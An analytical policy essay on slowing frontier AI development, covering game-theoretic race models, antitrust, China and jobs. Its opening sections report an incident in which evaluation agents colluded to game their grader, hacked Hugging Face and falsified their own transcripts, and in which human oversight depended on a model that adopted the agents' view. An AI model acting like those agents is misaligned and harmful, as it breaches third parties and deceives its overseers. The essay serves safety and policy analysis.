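On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task. The test's designers estimated that the task was impossible as set for 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another through an internal software tool.

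About 1,200 agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work and ran joint projects to fool the program they expected to grade them. One project grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and they got deep into the company's systems and reached private records. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the text the agents produced while reasoning.

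From this text, the investigators inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Stealing the answers was a lesser aim, since many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. (Words such as "confident" describe what the agents wrote and don't imply anything about experience.) Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because the results might help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing.

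The agents were also wrong about how the test was graded. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained them improperly. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Because of this mistake, many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified passages, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell.

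OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity caused an outage and the company found that agents had gained administrator access to the same internal tool. It paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness and restarted with a clean copy on 7 July. Within about a day the new agents were communicating again. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

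#### What the incident does and does not support

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief, in September, to the incident. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long expected people to lose control if an AI system had a misaligned goal (one its makers did not intend), was able to pursue it, and ran in surroundings that did not stop it. In his view this had now happened outside the laboratory. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the brief found OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Safeguards designed today might fail against agents that understand and plan around them, so "the traditional model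 of safeguarding is unravelling".

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the transcripts suggests that they were seeking power or trying to harm people. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and one OpenAI researcher said that some of the agents' training had rewarded collaboration with other agents. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The agents were not doing AI research, so the incident cannot show that faster research caused the failure.

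Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, so they disagree that concerns beyond OpenAI's security are speculation. The restart on 7 July gives them some support, since OpenAI fixed the hole it knew about and the agents found another way.

The investigation itself provides more direct evidence that oversight is falling behind. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They say they could not have done a comparable investigation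 in the time they had without it. The investigators already depended on a system of the kind they were overseeing, before any company had automated its research.

### Premise 3: The harm could be catastrophic

The July attack did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After that, the possible harm would keep growing with the models' abilities. This is one executive's extrapolation, and he gives no probability for it.

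The usual example of how AI could cause mass death is a virus. Fist and Khan cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. They distinguish dangers by whether defenders can keep up with attackers. In cybersecurity they may, because companies can give defenders early access to a new model so they can repair software before attackers get the same abilities. In biology the attacker may keep the advantage, because nobody can protect eight billion people in a few weeks. The economist Noah Smith, who owns the blog, writes in his introduction to the essay that he sees a substantial chance of AI killing most people on Earth with a virus within a decade or two, and that it may not matter much whether a person or a rogue agent releases it.

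Fist and Khan add a harm that does not require misaligned AI. Companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay would put a company's internal models much further ahead of what everybody else has, and that company could gain an extreme advantage in hacking, persuasion or economic power. A slowdown would narrow this gap only if it applied to the models that companies use internally.

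Fist and Khan concede that existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate, and call them plausible if companies automate much of their research. The UN panel's preliminary report, covered in Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), warned that AI is outpacing both science and policy, and that nobody can guarantee it will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a weak finding, since the same could be said of many technologies. The case for a slowdown requires the probability of catastrophe to be high enough to matter, and the sources differ enormously on that probability. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to reach automated AI researchers before they know how to align them, or make them reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic says it is least certain about alignment under full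 recursive self-improvement, and does not rule out that models will solve the problem themselves.

### Premise 4: Extra time can be turned into safety

A delay is worth having only if people use the time. Amodei rejects the 2023 pause because he thinks researchers would have learned little from that year's models, which could not act coherently as agents or seriously deceive anyone. He compares studying them to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

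Researchers could use the time to find out how training produced the behaviour seen in July and whether the same agents would have gone further, two questions the investigators had to leave open. Developers could build monitoring that still works when a model tries to get around it, and could seal off their test environments properly. Embedded evaluators could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Fist and Khan would also strengthen society's defences by using AI to repair widely used software, preparing for engineered diseases, and developing the technology to verify an agreement. The UN panel points to practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, though one of its members, Qinghua Lu, cautions that these may not be enough for more autonomous agents.

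#### Objection: safety research needs frontier models

Amodei's argument about 2023 can also be used against a slowdown today. If 2023 models were too weak to show the failures that matter now, 2026 models may be too weak to show the failures that will matter in 2028. On this view, researchers should keep building because each new model lets them study problems they could not study before.

The reply depends on the kind of limit. A complete halt to training would leave researchers with old models, but under a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, safety researchers could use the new model at once while capability researchers waited. The questions left over from July also concern models that already exist, so answering them doesn't require a stronger one. The objection might become stronger after a year or two of that work, but it is a poor reason to start the next model before studying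 the current one.

Another version of the objection is that stronger AI will do the safety work itself. Anthropic has tried this by giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

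If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, capability need not outpace control, and a slowdown would hold back both. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Much of alignment research has no scoring rule and consists largely of checking whether a good score means what it appears to mean. The agents in July put most of their effort into getting a good score that meant nothing. This gives some reason to expect automation to help capability research first. Nobody has directly compared the two speedups, and the comparison probably matters more to the argument than the exact pace of either.

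#### Objection: paused progress may return as a sudden jump

If a pause stops large training runs but allows research and chip purchases to continue, improvements accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what a given amount of computation can achieve each year, and that a company doubles its computing power over the same period. After a one-year pause, its first new model could use six times the effective computation of its last one. Without the pause, the company might have reached that level in three releases, each using about 1.8 times the effective computation of the one before. Developers and the public would have had two intermediate models to learn from, and those models' failures would presumably have been milder.

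In the extreme case, progress catches up to where it would have been without the pause, and the only lasting effect is what people learned during it. Automated research makes this catch-up more likely because copies of a model can keep improving methods while the large machines are idle.

This objection applies most strongly to a pause on training alone, which is the simplest rule to explain and the one that the 2023 letter asked for. It applies less to a cap on the computing power that a company uses for research, which slows the build-up of new methods, or to a speed limit, which spreads progress over more steps. Those who want a halt can also require that it end gradually, with a limit on the size of the step from each model to the next.

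### Premise 5: A slowdown costs less than the risk it removes

Amodei wants to go slower, but he is also among the most emphatic about the harm delay would do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Fist and Khan expect new cures and abundant robotic labour, and say slowing AI would be a drastic step.

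One can put the comparison as an inequality. A slowdown is worthwhile if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × size of the catastrophe > cost of the delay

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would soon prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a slowdown postpones this by a year, so that six million more people die. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the slowdown saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the probability by more than about one in 1,400. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the cut must be more than about one in 270. People who think that the risk of extinction is several per cent, and that a year of safety work would remove a good part of it, will conclude that the delay saves lives on balance, even on the most hopeful view of medicine.

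The result is very different for smaller disasters. If a year's delay reduced world output by 1%, it would cost more than $1 trillion. Preventing a botnet from doing $500 billion of damage would not justify that cost, even if the slowdown were certain to prevent it. The argument therefore holds only if the slowdown makes the gravest harms less likely, and those are the harms with the least direct evidence. If a badly designed slowdown merely let less careful developers catch up, as Anthropic warns it could, it might make those harms more likely.

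Fist and Khan argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because companies could move people and computing power into putting existing AI to use. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists use without waiting for a better general-purpose model. This shift would preserve much of the benefit, but some cures may depend on abilities that no model yet has, and delaying those would be a real loss. The size of the loss also depends on the type of limit. A ban on new data centres, which Fist and Khan cite as an example of ill-considered policy, would hold back medical and commercial uses along with frontier research, whereas shifting computing power from research to customers would leave those uses unharmed.

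Fist and Khan would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous enough to restrict, and at what thresholds, so that people who disagree about how far automation will go could still agree on what to do if it reaches those thresholds. Without this preparation, they expect frightened politicians to impose something worse. Lifland and colleagues think there is no time left to prepare, and want the whole industry to pause before anyone builds an automated researcher. The two groups also disagree about what to do with the American lead in AI. Fist and Khan want to extend it to gain more time for managing the risks, and a reader of their essay asked how that would fit with turning resources away from the frontier.

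## Why developers and states do not slow down alone

A developer that moves people and computing power away from the frontier falls behind unless its rivals do the same. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave this as their reason for turning to Washington. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one, and what terms an agreement would need, depend on how dangerous the players think racing is.

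### A game with two players

Leaving the danger aside at first, suppose two developers, or two countries, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 points if both slow down, but only 2 if both race, because they spend more and neither ends up ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The numbers are invented, but most people who describe the race would rank the outcomes in this order.

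Now let p be the chance that racing ends in a disaster that leaves both players with nothing. Every outcome in which either player races is then worth (1 − p) times its original value.

| Outcome for one player | Before risk | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the other slows | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Slows while the other slows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races while the other races | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
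| Slows while the other races | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.1, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 3.6 rather than 3 if the other slows, and 1.8 rather than 0.9 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1.8, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

At p = 0.4, racing against a rival that slows pays only 2.4, so a player who expects the other to slow wants to slow too. A player who expects the other to race still races, because 1.2 is better than 0.6. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both slowing and both racing are stable, and the result depends on what each player expects of the other. The switch comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as slowing together:

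4 × (1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.25

In the prisoner's dilemma an agreement needs penalties. At p = 0.1 a player gains 0.6 by breaking it, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty for each one has to exceed 1.2. In the assurance game nobody wants to cheat a partner who is slowing, and the agreement needs mainly trust and proof of compliance. It may need a lot of trust, though. A player should slow only if the probability that the other will slow is greater than

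(1 − p) / 3p

This is 50% at p = 0.4 and 78% at p = 0.3. When p is just above the switch, a player has to be almost certain of what the other will do.

Governments that disagree about p face different incentives. Suppose one puts p at 0.4 and the other at 0.1. The second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too if it knows this. Inspections that would satisfy the first government would not change the second's choice, because the second is not racing out of doubt that others would comply. It would need a penalty, or evidence that the danger is greater than it thought. The disputed evidence about loss of control therefore matters for diplomacy too, because a finding that raised a sceptical government's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 would achieve much of what a penalty would.

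The game also treats the choice as a single event. Companies and states meet repeatedly, so each can respond to cheating by racing again, and that threat usually makes cooperation easier. The threat is weaker if one round can decide the outcome. Anthropic has a similar worry, that whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead".

### More teams, and what they know about each other

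*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

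In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. Against this, it runs an extra risk of ε in the one case in n (the number of teams) in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

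and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase. It rises when capability varies more between teams, because cutting corners then does less to decide who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

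| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. Surprisingly, the risk is higher when every team knows where the others stand. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. It takes almost no precautions if a rival is just behind, but with a large enough lead it can take all of them without falling behind.

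There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. In the middle row of the table, adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Frontier companies learn much about one another from public benchmarks and frequent releases, which puts them close to the bottom row. Embedded evaluators could make this worse if they published each company's progress. But the model doesn't include agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust that an agreement requires. An evaluator might avoid the problem by reporting only whether a company had kept its commitments, not how capable its newest AI system is.

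### Offers to slow down if others do

In an assurance game, the natural first move is a conditional promise. Anthropic came close to making one in June 2026. It wrote that if systems existed for checking on other developers, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and some assurance that nobody could use the slowdown to secretly get ahead.

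"Expect" is weaker than "promise", and the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds those systems. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which game the company thinks it is in. A company that privately put p at 0.1 could make the same offer and then race once the others had slowed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before publishing the essay. A Chinese developer deciding whether to trust the offer would take that into account, though it does not show bad faith.

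Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman quickly matched Amodei's September commitment to embedded evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) adds that OpenAI was holding off on its own listing in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Altman also wrote that monitoring and similar measures have significant costs, and that pacing would be worth them. Neither the commitment to evaluators nor the delayed listing limits how fast OpenAI develops its models.

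### The antitrust obstacle

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter but would prefer the labs to design their own mechanisms before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. American competition law makes it risky for labs to agree on such mechanisms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a textbook example. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has exactly this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

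The features that make a pause effective also increase its legal risk. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal pact with duties to notify, checks and penalties for cheating would work best, but it would also give a plaintiff written proof of the agreement.

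Good intentions may not protect cooperating AI companies from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even joint safety testing and information sharing.

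Soon after the September essay, on 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked documents and rely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating,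 but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. One weakness in their case may be that the companies' clearest shared commitment by then was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict any company's output.

In the two-player game, this kind of law penalises slowing together, the choice that is better for both companies. At p = 0.4, slowing together is worth 3 to each company and racing alone is worth 2.4. If each expects legal costs of 0.7 from slowing together, that choice is worth only 2.3, less than racing alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

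Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement to stop are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposals for legislation would work this way. The waiver has attracted strong opposition. Huamani and Chan quote a reply from Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such a consequential technology. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver a ruse. An American waiver would also not change European law, and Constantin notes that Europe has nobody to ask for an equivalent. These problems with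 private pacts give governments a reason to set the limits themselves, by statute or treaty.

### Would China overtake?

Congress could set a limit, but Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in frontier AI. Judging this fear requires measuring both how far behind Chinese models are now and how fast Chinese companies could move if the Americans slowed. People often confuse the two.

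Chinese models are only some months behind American ones. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes China's labs as "not far behind" and their talent as world-class. It thinks they lag because they are short of computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls, so it has a stake in this explanation, but independent estimates also show a severe shortage.

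Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, covers one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images of cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip information to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about four times its capacity at the start of May, and draws 170 megawatts. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A companion article from the same month put the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly a year at Horinger and about 25 days at Colossus 2.

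Chip production shows the same pattern, and is a broader measure of the two countries than a comparison of single sites. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of this memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a total advantage in computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028.

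Those figures leave out chips that China buys or smuggles, which could quickly increase its computing power. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations found that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An American decision about exports could therefore shrink the lead more than a moderate speed limit would.

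#### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique. In a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

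The effect of an American slowdown depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models. If they stay close mainly by copying, they will also slow down when there are fewer new models to copy. They might draw level during a long pause, but copying alone would not take them past the frontier. If their progress is mostly their own, they will keep going at nearly the same speed. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, leans towards the more reassuring view. It argues that model quality depends mainly on computing power, where America leads, and that new methods spread quickly between the two countries or get stolen. It also argues that China is more likely to win in applying AI to things like manufacturing, which a limit on frontier development would hardly affect.

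#### How much lead a slowdown could spend

Suppose that the American lead is six months, that China continues at full speed, and that American developers slow to a fraction r of their previous pace. The lead then lasts for

6 / (1 − r) months

If the leader slows to 90% of its old pace, its lead over China lasts five years. At half pace the lead lasts one year, and under a complete halt it lasts six months. It would last longer than this if Chinese progress depends on copying, and less time if China obtains many more chips.

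By this measure, America could adopt a speed limit on its own and still keep its lead. The delay of about two months that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period would use up a third of a six-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would exceed the whole lead, so it would need Chinese participation. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed in September does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

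Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls in place. Mowshowitz reports and agrees with Amodei's answer to the China objection, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In the race model, however, a leader's safety depends on its lead divided by its enmity. Export controls probably increase both, so they may not make the leader safer.

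### Can a leader slow down alone?

Huamani and Chan observe that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down whenever they liked. Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. Axios reports that OpenAI did so briefly in the summer, when it paused its model training because of the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei believes that one company's restraint can spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead. The evaluators fit his account, since Anthropic committed to them on its own and OpenAI followed. But admitting evaluators is a small step compared with slowing down, and a company gains ground if it keeps its pace while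 a rival slows. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from behind, though with less force. This weakens the case for staying in front.

In the two-player game, slowing alone is never the better choice. That result assumes that the player who slows loses half of what it would have had and that the danger stays the same. Neither assumption has to hold for a leader that is far enough ahead. Suppose p is 0.1 and the leader can slow down without losing its place, so that slowing alone is worth 1.9 before risk instead of 1. Racing is worth 1.8 after risk, so slowing alone is better if it brings the chance of disaster below about 5%. This is plausible if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. It is much less plausible if any careless developer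 a few months behind could cause the same disaster.

A single company has little room to slow down, because its American rivals release new models every few weeks. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause. The United States has more room, because it leads China by some months in models and by far more in chips. It could use part of that lead by passing a law that binds every American frontier company equally, so that none would fall behind another. It could do this before reaching any agreement with China.

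## Would a slowdown protect jobs?

Congress would need public support to pass a law that slows every American frontier AI company, and many voters worry about AI's effect on jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, according to TechEquity's research review *AI & Jobs*.

Many prominent advocates of a slowdown mention jobs, but few make them their main argument. In a speech to the Senate after the November midterms, Sanders asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he listed job security, privacy, democracy and children's emotional wellbeing among the things at risk, but that his ultimate concern was the future of humanity. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise warns of economic displacement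 alongside loss of freedom and extinction, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. In his September essay, Amodei counted "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but it was not one of the two developments he said had changed his mind about pace.

Other people worry about the speed of economic change without asking for slower AI development. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes a statement, signed by Bengio, that predicts a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. The statement calls on governments and industry to steer AI towards complementing people. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that labour policy could buy time "by slowing down job loss".

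The claim that slower frontier development would protect jobs depends on four premises: AI is displacing workers or soon will, displacing workers quickly does more harm than displacing the same number slowly, a limit on frontier AI would slow displacement, and no cheaper remedy would work as well.

### Is AI displacing workers?

The best-known evidence that it is comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In the latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study first released in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could take over or speed up.

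Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people in June 2026 than they would have if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people use it mostly to help with their own work.

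Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, and their own checks give reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole gap. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll sample is also unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 it shows a gap of 13 points, whereas a large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of about 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most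 for education, health and public administration.

Denmark allows a more direct test, because its statistics office can link workers' answers about AI to their pay records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. It compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT appeared, using records up to December 2024. Users earned more, but they already did before chatbots existed. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. A 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found minimal effects. Even people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day saw no change in pay. Most users said they spent the saved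 time on other tasks.

Young workers' share of jobs has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of early-career staff more than others did. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an extra reduction of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the total decline of about 0.6 points, which is less than a quarter.

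Despite their different headline results, the American and Danish studies both found fewer young people in exposed occupations, and neither found general job losses. They differ on the cause, mainly because they make different comparisons. The American study compares occupations, so anything else that has hurt young office workers since 2022 can look like an effect of AI. The Danish study compares workplaces, so it would miss an effect that reached all of them. It also counts an employer as a non-adopter if it has stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of AI but has not yet introduced it. The Danish records end in 2024, when AI agents could do much less, whereas the gap in the American data kept widening for another 18 months.

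Newer American estimates are also mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations aren't losing their jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones. Both findings could be right, since a gradual rise in unemployment over four years might not appear as a jump in one summer. An October analysis from Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to *Economists Test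 AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, give a much larger figure. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. But this method counts every departure from the old trend, whatever caused it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

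Forecast job losses are much larger than any in these data. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, while slower hiring reduces employment by another 3%. In June, Briggs described the 9% as about 15 million people over a decade. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), the labour economist Guy Berger expects a lot of unpleasant disruption but no persistent mass unemployment.

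AI has probably made it harder for young people to get a first job in some office occupations, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence so far does not support the claim that AI is displacing workers more broadly, so anyone who wants to slow AI to protect jobs in general has to rely on forecasts.

### Does the speed of change matter?

Suppose an industry has 1,000,000 jobs and AI eliminates 300,000 of them. About 40,000 workers retire or leave for other reasons each year, and employers can leave their posts empty. Layoffs then depend on how long the decline takes:

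layoffs = jobs eliminated − (yearly leavers × years), or zero if this is negative

If AI eliminates 300,000 jobs over three years, 120,000 people leave anyway and employers lay off the other 180,000. If the same cuts take ten years, 400,000 people leave anyway, so employers don't have to lay anyone off and can hire 100,000 newcomers. Without AI, they would have hired 400,000 over those ten years.

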